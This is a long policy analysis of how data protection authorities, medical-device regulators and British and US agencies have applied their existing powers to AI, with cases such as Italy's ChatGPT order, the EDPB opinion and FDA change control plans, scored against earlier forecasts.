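Besides consent, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts five lawful bases for processing personal data: a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. An employer who sends salary figures to the tax office relies on a legal obligation, and a hospital can read an unconscious patient's records to protect vital interests. None of the six bases ranks above the others, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR.

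Consent works badly for training on web pages. It has to be free and informed, so the developer would need to contact everyone the pages mention, including people it knows only as a name in an old forum thread. People can also withdraw consent, and a developer can't easily remove one person's contribution from a finished model.

A developer that relies on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask for consent first, but people have a right to object. This default greatly affects how much data the developer can use. Suppose it has data on 1,000 people, and only 5 percent of them respond to a privacy notice. It can use the data of at most 50 people if it needs consent, but at least 950 if it relies on legitimate interests.

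Someone who exercises the right to object must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer can refuse if it demonstrates compelling reasons to continue processing their data.

### The three-step test for legitimate interests

A developer can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override the interests and rights of the people concerned. For example, a company that wanted to train a chatbot on a billion public web pages on this basis would have to meet all three conditions.

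The purpose test requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB cites developing a conversational assistant as an interest that may qualify. Collecting pages in case they become useful would be too speculative.

The necessity test requires the company to ask whether it could achieve the same purpose with less personal data, or none. It probably can't remove every name, since a chatbot trained without politicians' names would answer questions about politics poorly. But it could replace private individuals' names and email addresses with invented ones, which the EDPB suggests may suit language models.

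The balance depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. A minister who publishes a speech can expect strangers to copy it, but a woman who wrote about her divorce on a public support forum in 2009 probably didn't expect a chatbot developer to collect her post. A developer can improve its case by skipping sites that refuse automated collection, excluding especially sensitive sites, and waiting before training so that people have time to object. Safeguards that the law already requires don't help its case.

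The company might well pass, but it can't be sure in advance, because the EDPB leaves the decision to national authorities case by case.

The test also does not solve the harder problem of sensitive data. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item can make it unlawful to process the whole set. If 1 percent of the billion pages contain sensitive data and the company's filter catches 99.9 percent of those, the company would still collect 10,000 of them. The EDPB's opinion mentions the ruling but does not analyse how it applies to AI training.

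### Italy's action against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment at the time, so any national authority could act. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI then blocked Italian users.

On 11 April the Garante announced conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to the use of their data in training, and correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to ask users their age and run an information campaign. Most relevant to the consent prediction, the Garante told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the lawful basis for training, and to rely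 on either consent or legitimate interests. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline in *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the alleged violations:

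- OpenAI had no adequate lawful basis for training.
- Its privacy policy was deficient.
- It had no system for verifying users' ages.
- It had not notified the Garante of the data breach.
- It had not run the campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish what OpenAI had done before then. The court held that the Garante should instead have transferred the case to Ireland, as other national authorities had done with their cases.

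ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Until it does, there is little enforcement in Europe. The annulled fine was the only one any authority had imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

### What the Italian order could change

The temporary restriction was much more effective than the fine. Within a month, OpenAI had changed what it told people and given them new ways to object. The fine came nineteen months after the restriction and was later overturned. A forecaster who counted only fines would therefore underestimate what these authorities can do.

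But OpenAI could meet every condition without changing what the model could do. The restriction also applied only in Italy, so someone in France who wanted help writing malicious software could keep using ChatGPT throughout April.

### When a model itself contains personal data

The Irish authority asked the EDPB for its opinion in September 2024 because national authorities had no common position on AI models. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority had argued that large language models do not store personal data, since they consist of numbers rather than records. If that were always true, the GDPR would not apply to a finished model, although it would still apply to the model's training and to users' conversations with it.

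The EDPB rejected the general claim that AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. A model can absorb personal data into its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people can sometimes extract that data. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. A model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous.

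The EDPB gives no number for how unlikely this has to be. Suppose testers send a chatbot 100,000 queries and get a private phone number from its training data twice, a rate of 0.002 percent. If ordinary use had the same rate and the chatbot answered 10 million queries a day, it would reveal a private phone number 200 times a day.

Developers have to support any claim of anonymity with evidence, such as records of how they filtered the data and results of tests against known attacks. If an authority can't confirm the claim from that evidence, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

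The opinion also covers models that developers trained unlawfully.

| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and its developer uses it | The authority decides case by case whether the original violation makes later use unlawful |
| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company should have checked how the developer obtained the data, especially if an authority or court had already found a violation |
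| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model if this involves no personal data |

The authority can still punish the developer for the original training in all three situations. It can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful data. If erasing only that data isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate.

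Ordering a developer to erase a frontier model would be one of the most drastic things a regulator could do to it. But the order would be based on unlawful training, so the developer could train a new model on lawful data. The EDPB mentions retraining as a possible remedy. The new model could be as capable and dangerous as the old one.

### Guidance in France and a suspension in South Korea

France's authority, the CNIL, published guidance in June 2025 that accepts legitimate interests as a common legal basis for developing AI, including on scraped web pages. Like the EDPB, it expects developers to adopt safeguards, such as not scraping sites that refuse it and deleting irrelevant personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner takes a similar view of scraped data.

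South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has relied more on consent. In February 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea on the commission's recommendation. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they had typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed that month.

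Like Italy's, the suspension was a quick restriction followed by changes and a return, and it had the same limit. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in South Korea with enough computing power could run it throughout the suspension. This would have been fine for privacy, since a person who runs a model on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek, but it makes the suspension almost irrelevant to frontier risk.

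### The EU's proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported Article 88c if it came with safeguards (Agence Europe (2026)). In April the member states opposed it. Agence Europe's headline was that they had "definitively" ruled it out, but on 21 October they agreed on their own version.

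Under the member states' text, developers could use personal data without consent, subject to the usual balancing test. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whichever lawful basis the developer chose. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if it got there incidentally, and a developer that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's answers (Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*). These rules on sensitive data would largely solve the problem of the 10,000 sensitive pages.

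Campaigners strongly dislike the idea. The privacy group noyb called it "digital expropriation" in the headline of *AI* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, but this isn't good evidence that they oppose AI training. Germany's reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament then has to negotiate with the member states. The final text is uncertain, since the member states reversed their position within six months.

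The authorities' support in February is better evidence of how they think than their enforcement of the existing law. They were advising on new legislation and could have asked for a consent requirement, but asked for safeguards instead.

The package would also limit data breach reports, which often prompt authorities to act. Companies must currently report a breach to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the member states' text, they would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. Authorities would therefore hear about fewer incidents at AI companies.

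### Brazil's authority asks for a larger role

In 2024 Brazil's Senate was considering Bill 2338, which would create a national system of AI regulators under one coordinating authority and let the government choose that authority. The country's data protection agency, the ANPD, argued in its comments on the bill, *PL 2338* (2024), that it was the best candidate to coordinate the system. Its main reasons were that data protection already extends across the public and private sectors, and that the agency had the necessary technical and regulatory expertise.

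Sector regulators such as the central bank and Anatel, which wanted to keep its own powers, would remain part of the system. But the ANPD proposed that only the coordinator should impose the law's sanctions, and that the coordinator's powers over AI should take precedence over those of other agencies.

Many of the ANPD's detailed changes came from the way it already worked.

| Change to the bill | The ANPD's reason |
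|---|---|
| Add daily fines | Brazil's data protection law already has them |
| Allow the authority to handle complaints in groups | The same law allows it, and handling each one separately would be too costly |
| Redefine the AI officer that companies appoint | The role should match the existing data protection officer |
| Let regulators "establish" test schemes, not "authorise" them | Some regulators, including the ANPD, do not work through licences |

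The last change is an unusually clear case of carry-over, because a regulator that routinely issues licences would have had little reason to object to the word "authorise". The EU's AI Act probably had some influence too, since the ANPD pointed out that the Act also uses "establish".

The ANPD's rules usually apply when personal data is used, but the agency accepted the bill's coverage of AI that used none. It even proposed removing a criterion that treated AI as riskier when the people affected were easy to identify, while keeping one about systemic harm, such as damage to cybersecurity. The agency thus carried over its procedures without its focus on personal data. This is only moderately strong evidence, because the bill's drafters had chosen the broad scope before the ANPD commented.

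The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. A year later, the government sent Congress a complementary bill that would create the national system and name the ANPD as its coordinator. An ANPD director, Iagê Zendron Miola, publicly supported it (Baumert, 2025, *ANPD supports Brazilian government's AI bill, outlines governance plans*).

As of August 2026, Brazil still had no general AI law. Bill 2338 was waiting for a committee report in the lower house, which had planned to vote in May but had not done so or set a new date. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. The ANPD therefore did not yet have a legal mandate for the role, though it had the government's backing.

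In the meantime, the agency has set up a regulatory sandbox, in which selected companies test products under its supervision for a limited time. The three companies it chose make a security platform for AI agents, a railway management system and a medical AI tool. The first cycle of tests began in March 2026, and the sandbox was due to run until December.

The security company uses synthetic data instead of real people's data, and the railway company replaces identifying details with codes. Any data protection officer would be familiar with both methods. The work on AI agents could help with frontier risk, because a hijacked agent can do serious damage. But none of the three products is a frontier model, and companies that volunteer for a sandbox are unlikely to be the ones a regulator most needs to inspect.

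### Scoring the data protection forecast

The last column below scores the simpler prediction that authorities would insist on consent, and the others score the original forecast.

| Case | Instrument | Trigger | Addressee | Institutional form | Consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's action against ChatGPT | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit | No: consent or legitimate interests |
| EDPB opinion | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit | No |
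| French guidance | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit | No |
| South Korea and DeepSeek | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit | Yes, for sending data abroad |
| ANPD's comments on Bill 2338 | Partly: existing sanctions, but new duties for AI | Miss: AI of any kind | Miss: anyone who develops or uses AI | Hit, with a new mandate | No |

The broader forecast was very accurate, but the prediction that authorities would ask developers to get consent was right only once. Authorities more often asked developers to justify their use of data, explain it and let people object.

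A forecaster would learn less from this than the score suggests. The authorities in the first three cases all apply the same EU law, and the Italian and French ones both sit on the EDPB. The trigger was also nearly certain in four of the cases, because those authorities have no power over AI that doesn't involve personal data. The forecast did worst in Brazil, the only case in which an authority could ask for more. This suggests that the focus on personal data comes largely from the statutes, and that an authority with a new mandate, such as the Dutch one, might behave differently.

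### A dangerous model that complies

A hypothetical company trains a model to find flaws in the software that controls industrial equipment. It buys code and equipment manuals, generates artificial network traffic, and removes programmers' names from code comments. Its testers try every known method of extracting personal data from the model and find nothing. Customers run the model on their own servers, so the company never sees what they type.

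A data protection inspector would have almost nothing to criticise about an AI model that can write an attack to shut down a city's water treatment plant, if the model is anonymous by the EDPB's standard, the company has kept good records, and nobody's privacy has suffered.

The EDPB does let authorities consider misuse when they weigh a developer's legitimate interests against people's rights. They may ask whether the developer has tried to prevent harmful uses such as deepfakes, phishing, fraud and manipulative AI agents. A chatbot developer that trains on scraped web pages therefore has some legal reason to add safeguards. An authority might be able to ask about cyberattacks too, since the EDPB's list is only illustrative. But the question arises only when a developer relies on legitimate interests to use personal data, and the company with the industrial model doesn't use any.

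## What medical-device regulators propose for AI

Medical-device regulators can keep a product off the market until its manufacturer shows that it works, which few other regulators can do with AI. They were forecast to use this power over AI with a medical purpose, and those outside the United States mostly have. But their power depends heavily on the purpose the manufacturer claims, so a general chatbot can answer medical questions without any device regulator having reviewed it.

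### A mammogram reader at the FDA

The South Korean company Lunit sells INSIGHT MMG, software that helps radiologists find signs of breast cancer on mammograms. That intended use makes it a medical device in the United States.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, with the riskiest in Class III, and puts cancer-detection software like Lunit's in Class II. Most Class II products that need a review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process instead. Most Class III products need full premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

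According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency received Lunit's application for version 1.1.10 on 30 January 2026 and found the software substantially equivalent 83 days later, on 23 April.

The company's duties continue after the sale. A manufacturer generally must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This rule works better for a pacemaker that stops than for software that overlooks a tumour. The patient may not find out about the tumour for a year, and nobody may know whether to blame the software, the radiologist or a poor image.

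FDA review is also less demanding than many people assume. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a study of 903 AI devices the agency had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 24 percent had no clinical performance study. Only 8 percent of the investigations were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test and then collected new cases, and 2 percent were randomised trials. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, though they may also differ from the others in ways that affect recalls. The forecast of evidence before sale was therefore right, but that evidence usually did not come from clinical trials.

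### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The FDA had first cleared Lunit's mammogram software in 2021, and the 2026 application was for a later version. Developers can improve AI by retraining it on new data, but a fresh review for every significant update would be slow. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

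The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA (2025) reissued the following August, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that a plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes. A manufacturer can't ask permission to improve its product in whatever way seems best at the time.

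One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the original software detects 90 percent of emergencies, and the plan lets an update lose up to 3 percentage points. The accuracy floor is then 87 percent. The manufacturer tests the retrained version on 1,000 recorded emergencies, and it detects 895 of them, or 89.5 percent, with far fewer false alarms. Because the result could be partly luck, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval has to be above the floor:

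0.895 − 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.876

The update passes, and the manufacturer can release it without a new application if it has followed the rest of the plan. If the manufacturer had tested the update on only 200 emergencies and detected the same 89.5 percent, the lower end would have been about 85.3 percent and the update would have failed.

In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares the update with the original device rather than the latest version, which keeps small losses from adding up. If each update could lose 3 percentage points compared with the one before, five updates could reduce detection from 90 to 75 percent without any review.

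Suppose retraining also lets the software predict that a patient will become unstable. To advertise this, the manufacturer must submit a new application, even if the alarms are as accurate as before, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places.

| Authorised software | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
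|---|---|---|
| Analyses photographs of skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A version for patients instead of doctors |
| Recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

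Training can also give frontier models abilities that nobody planned. But in the intensive-care example, the manufacturer notices the new ability and wants to sell it. A frontier developer would not advertise that its model could help with weapons, so a review that depends on new claims would probably miss that ability.

Change plans are good evidence of the FDA's habits because the agency was doing more than applying an old statute. It suggested them in a 2019 discussion paper and said it might need new legal authority, which Congress granted in December 2022. The FDA could have proposed something very different, such as licensing AI developers, but it proposed a more flexible version of the review it already did.

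### South Korea's guidance on generative devices

South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act took effect in January 2025. The same month, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) published guidance on approving generative AI medical devices. MFDS (2025) describes it as case studies and advice on preparing applications. In its summary, *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025), the law firm Shin & Kim calls the guidance the first of its kind in the world.

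The ministry classifies a product as a device based on its medical purpose. Software that analyses a patient's records and writes a personal treatment plan is a device, and so is software that listens to a recording of someone's voice for early signs of Parkinson's disease. Software that only searches or summarises records is not a device, and neither is a program that turns a doctor's dictation into a summary.

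Applicants have to explain how the generative model works, which cloud services it uses and what precautions users should take, such as having a doctor check the output. They also submit performance measurements and evidence that the model works clinically. One suggested method is RADPEER, a scale that radiologists already use to rate each other's readings. The guidance also lists hazards specific to generative AI, including hallucination, inconsistent answers and a failure to indicate uncertainty, according to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

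The ministry has since approved products of this kind. In June 2026 it approved DEEPNOID's M4CXR, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, as a Class 3 device (Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). Class 3 is the second-highest of South Korea's four risk classes.

The ministry's treatment of foundation models matters most for frontier risk. The ministry oversees a foundation model if it is built into a medical application, but not if the application sends requests to a model that another company runs. Shin & Kim explain that a foundation model's developer may upgrade it regardless of what the application's manufacturer intends.

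This is understandable, because a manufacturer can't promise that someone else's model will stay the same. But outside models are also the most likely to change after approval. Suppose a hospital uses a program that drafts treatment plans with a frontier model over the internet. The ministry can review the program, but the model that writes the plans may be different a month later. The most capable closed models are usually available only over the internet, so the ministry's limit excludes most of them.

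The ministry has begun to evaluate companies as well as products. In slides published by IMDRF (2024), a forum of device regulators, the ministry said that generative products themselves are difficult to evaluate and that it would focus on companies' responsibility and management systems. In 2026 it set out how companies can have those systems certified, according to MLex's *South Korea sets management system guidelines in AI-applied medical products sector*.

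The idea of certifying companies came partly from the United States. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* traces an earlier Korean law on certifying developers to the FDA's Pre-Cert programme. The FDA ended its own pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to go further. Someone who knew only the ministry's history of product reviews would probably have missed its plan to certify companies.

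### Singapore's guidelines on the underlying model

Singapore's Ministry of Health and its device regulator, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), went further than South Korea in one respect. Their 2026 health guidelines include three provisions, addressed to the companies that provide general-purpose models, on evaluating the model itself as well as the medical product built on it.

Rules and guidance for particular sectors rarely address how to evaluate the underlying model. Schwab and colleagues found 97 sector-specific provisions across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only four were about evaluating the model, and one of those came from Britain's competition authority. None of the four is enforceable. A developer that ignored Singapore's guidelines, for example, would face no penalty under them, though hospitals might prefer a competitor that followed them.

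Because the guidelines concern healthcare, a developer that followed them closely might test whether its model invents drug doses but never whether it helps with cyberattacks. But they do establish that a health regulator can ask about a model the device's manufacturer did not build. If Singapore later made the guidelines binding, the same three provisions could matter much more.

The HSA's advice on clinical trials shows why general models are hard for a device regulator to test. Researchers need to compare the AI's output with a reference standard, an agreed right answer that usually comes from clinical guidelines. For a new use with no clear guidelines, the HSA's *Guiding Principles for Conducting Clinical Trial for Machine Learning Enabled MDs* suggests that experts could agree on the reference standard. That is feasible for a program that looks for one disease, but a chatbot would need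 reference answers for almost everything a patient might ask.

### Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI as it does other medical software. AI with a medical purpose very probably counts as a device and must meet existing requirements before sale. Bird & Bird report that the agency, which published its AI plans in 2024, wants to move some software out of the lowest risk class and is preparing guidance on change plans. It also runs the AI Airlock, where it tests regulatory methods on real products with the health service and other organisations.

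Health Canada published guidance on machine-learning devices in February 2025. The regulator asks manufacturers for evidence before sale and lets them include change plans in their applications. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) applies its ordinary device rules to AI with a medical purpose.

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies review most higher-risk devices, and a product that passes can carry the CE mark. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that in 2025 Prof. Valmed became the first language model to receive the mark as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of four classes. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for many medical AI systems, but these are a poor test of the forecast because they came from legislators, not device regulators.

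| Guidance or plan | Instrument | Trigger | Addressee | Institutional form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's generative AI guidance, 2025 | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Canada's machine-learning guidance, 2025 | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| The MHRA's plans for AI devices | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Singapore's health guidelines, 2026 | Partly: evaluation, but only as advice | Hit: use in healthcare | Partly: also the developer of the underlying model | Hit, with the health ministry |

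The forecast did about as well here as for bank supervisors and has a similar weakness. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly wrote their principles on machine learning and change plans, so the correct predictions for Britain and Canada are not independent of each other or of the FDA documents on which the forecast was based. South Korea is better evidence, although its ministry also borrowed from the FDA.

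### The FDA narrows its own reach

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reduced the number of products it expects to review by revising two guidance documents, one on clinical decision support (software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients) and one on wellness products. Commissioner Marty Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither document mentions AI specifically. The agency did not ask for public comments first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

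The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It makes a similar exception for some risk scores.

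A program for doctors doesn't need FDA review if it predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said where the line falls between the two.

The FDA said it would choose not to act against these programs, but it did not say that they fall outside the law. It could therefore reverse that decision without waiting for Congress.

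The change for wellness products is larger. The FDA had warned the company WHOOP that its wristband's blood-pressure estimates were "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Under the new guidance, a wristband can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if it does not pierce the skin, is sold only for wellness and meets several other conditions. It may suggest that the user see a doctor, but it may not describe the reading as abnormal, so the user would have to guess the reason for the suggestion.

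Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation of software the next day. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the updates are not wholesale revisions. Honigman has a point about the law, since the statute and the FDA's definition of a wellness product are unchanged. But a company deciding whether to apply will care more about what the FDA enforces, and Gonzalez and Newberger expect many more wellness products to reach the market without review.

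The FDA narrowed its reviews of AI devices in January 2026, though intended use still decides which products need review. National politics seems to best explain why the agency reduced review rather than expanding it. The SEC had withdrawn its AI proposal in June 2025, and the OCC loosened its guidance on models in April 2026. The three agencies oversee different sectors, but under the same administration each loosened its own kind of rule.

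### A chatbot with no stated medical purpose

Prof. Valmed, the product with the CE mark, uses ChatGPT 4.0 to search a curated database of medical guidelines and published research. A doctor could ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, though it has no CE mark. The two products share much of their technology, but only Prof. Valmed's manufacturer claims a medical purpose for its product.

Regulators have mostly accepted this result. The MHRA wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably is. The TGA has a similar policy. It also treats a digital scribe, which writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient, as a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments that the doctor did not mention.

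Regulators have good reasons to rely on intended use. Removing a splinter with a kitchen knife does not make it a surgical instrument, and the knife's maker could not test it for everything people might do with it. If approval depended on actual use, search engines and medical encyclopaedias might need it too.

The argument is weaker when a company knows that many people use its product for health advice and designs features for them. Under American rules, the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from what the company says. This supports the Petrie-Flom Center's view of OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health. The January exemption for decision support would not help OpenAI much either, because it covers recommendations to health professionals, not patients.

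Regulators have started looking for ways to close the gap but have not yet proposed a firm rule. In December 2025 the MHRA asked for evidence to help a national commission recommend how Britain should regulate AI in healthcare. The FDA has so far only suggested ideas, in its August 2026 discussion paper. Others have suggested a body like the FDA for frontier models themselves.

American states have acted faster through other laws. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. A California law in force since January 2026 bans AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals. Both laws still depend largely on what a company offers or how it presents its product, so they may not cover a general chatbot that comforts a depressed user without calling it therapy.

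If a device regulator gained authority over general chatbots, it would probably test whether their medical answers were accurate. A model that knew more about toxic doses and infectious diseases would tend to do better on those tests, but some of that knowledge could also help someone make a weapon.

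## The same task given to different regulators

In February 2024, British ministers asked regulators with very different powers to explain by 30 April how they would apply the government's five principles for AI. The principles, published a year earlier, were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Because the regulators were all in the same country and had the same instruction, this case is easier to interpret than most of the cases so far, in which a regulator chose its own subject or a government chose a regulator for the tools it had.

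### Safety and fairness in Britain

The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists updates from thirteen regulators, including those for nuclear sites and schools. The regulators most relevant here, including the communications regulator Ofcom, interpreted "safety" and "fairness" quite differently from one another.

| Regulator | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Secure phone networks; less illegal and harmful content online | Fair treatment of customers and of people who appear in broadcasts |
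| Financial regulators | Sound models and services that survive disruption | Good outcomes for retail customers |
| CMA (competition) | Not directly within its remit | Fair dealing between firms; honest treatment of consumers |
| Information Commissioner | Security of personal data | Uses of data that people would expect and that do them no unjustified harm |
| MHRA (medical devices) | Devices that work as claimed; reports of faults | Devices that work for all groups of patients |

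The government's wording encouraged this variety. Its definition of fairness covered legal rights, discrimination and market outcomes, so the Information Commissioner and the CMA could each focus on the part it already worked on. An app that misses skin cancer on dark skin is unfair by the MHRA's standard even if it handles every photograph lawfully.

The government had also told regulators to work within their existing remits, so their reuse of their own tools is weak evidence of habit. The different meanings they gave to the same two words are better evidence, and the forecasts based on home sectors would have predicted most of those meanings.

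Forecasts based on a regulator's home sector would have failed for Ofcom, because a regulator's newest statute can matter more than the field it started in. The forecast for a telecom regulator was rules on consent and disclosure for calls, but Ofcom relied mainly on network security and on the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023. Someone who listed Ofcom's powers at the end of 2021, the usual cut-off in this test, would have missed those under the Act, which were the most important.

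None of these regulators treated safety as a question of what a frontier model can do, regardless of who uses it. Ofcom probably came closest, since it recognised that generative AI could help attackers write malware and find weaknesses in networks. But the security duties it enforces fall on network operators.

### What the British regulators did next

The instruction changed after the 2024 election. Bird & Bird point out that the Conservative government had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while Labour's action plan encourages them to promote innovation. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said the regulator will "not come after you every time something goes wrong".

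Several regulators then turned to test schemes. The FCA gave young companies access to data and Nvidia computing power, and in September 2025 it started a scheme in which firms try out AI in real conditions. The Information Commissioner and the MHRA also run sandboxes, and the energy regulator consulted on one. The FCA had pioneered regulatory sandboxes in 2016, so it was carrying over a method from its home sector. For the others, national politics or imitation seems a better explanation than home sector.

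Their enforcement differed more. By early 2026 the FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI. Ofcom had fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI "nudification" site, and opened an investigation concerning the Grok chatbot on the social network X. The fine was for failing to check users' ages, a duty that also applies to pornography sites without AI.

The Information Commissioner audited companies that make AI tools for recruitment. Some tools had scraped millions of profiles from job sites, and others let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics. The companies accepted all of the Commissioner's roughly 300 recommendations. The Commissioner also planned something unusual for a British regulator, which was to seek assurances from developers of foundation models, though these concern personal information in training data.

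### How regulators coordinate

The FCA, the CMA, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its 2025/26 plan includes working out how their rules apply to AI and resolving any conflicts between those rules. In October 2025 it asked businesses what problems they faced when deploying AI agents. The government funded a pilot advice service at the forum so that a company with a question for several regulators could ask it once.

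This is useful to a company building, say, a shopping agent that handles payments and personal data, but it does much less to address frontier risk. The forum has only its members' powers, so it can't act on a model's ability to help make a pathogen if that falls outside all four members' remits. The MHRA is not a member, although general chatbots that give medical advice would be a good subject for joint work.

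### The American campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave several US agencies the same goal of overriding state AI laws. It criticized "50 discordant" state standards and assigned each agency a different tool.

| Agency | Task in the order | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Challenge state AI laws in court | It went to court over Colorado's law, which the state replaced before any ruling |
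| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws; deny those states some broadband funding | It had announced neither the list nor the funding rules by late April 2026 |
| FCC | Consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | The deadline depends on Commerce's list |
| FTC | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws | It proposed a statement in July 2026 |

### The FCC and Section 253

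The FCC had started looking at state AI laws before the order. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that the Communications Act might let the agency override AI rules like those of California and New York. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025) describes this as a response to an earlier directive from the president. Two weeks later the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks and used one paragraph of it to ask about state AI laws.

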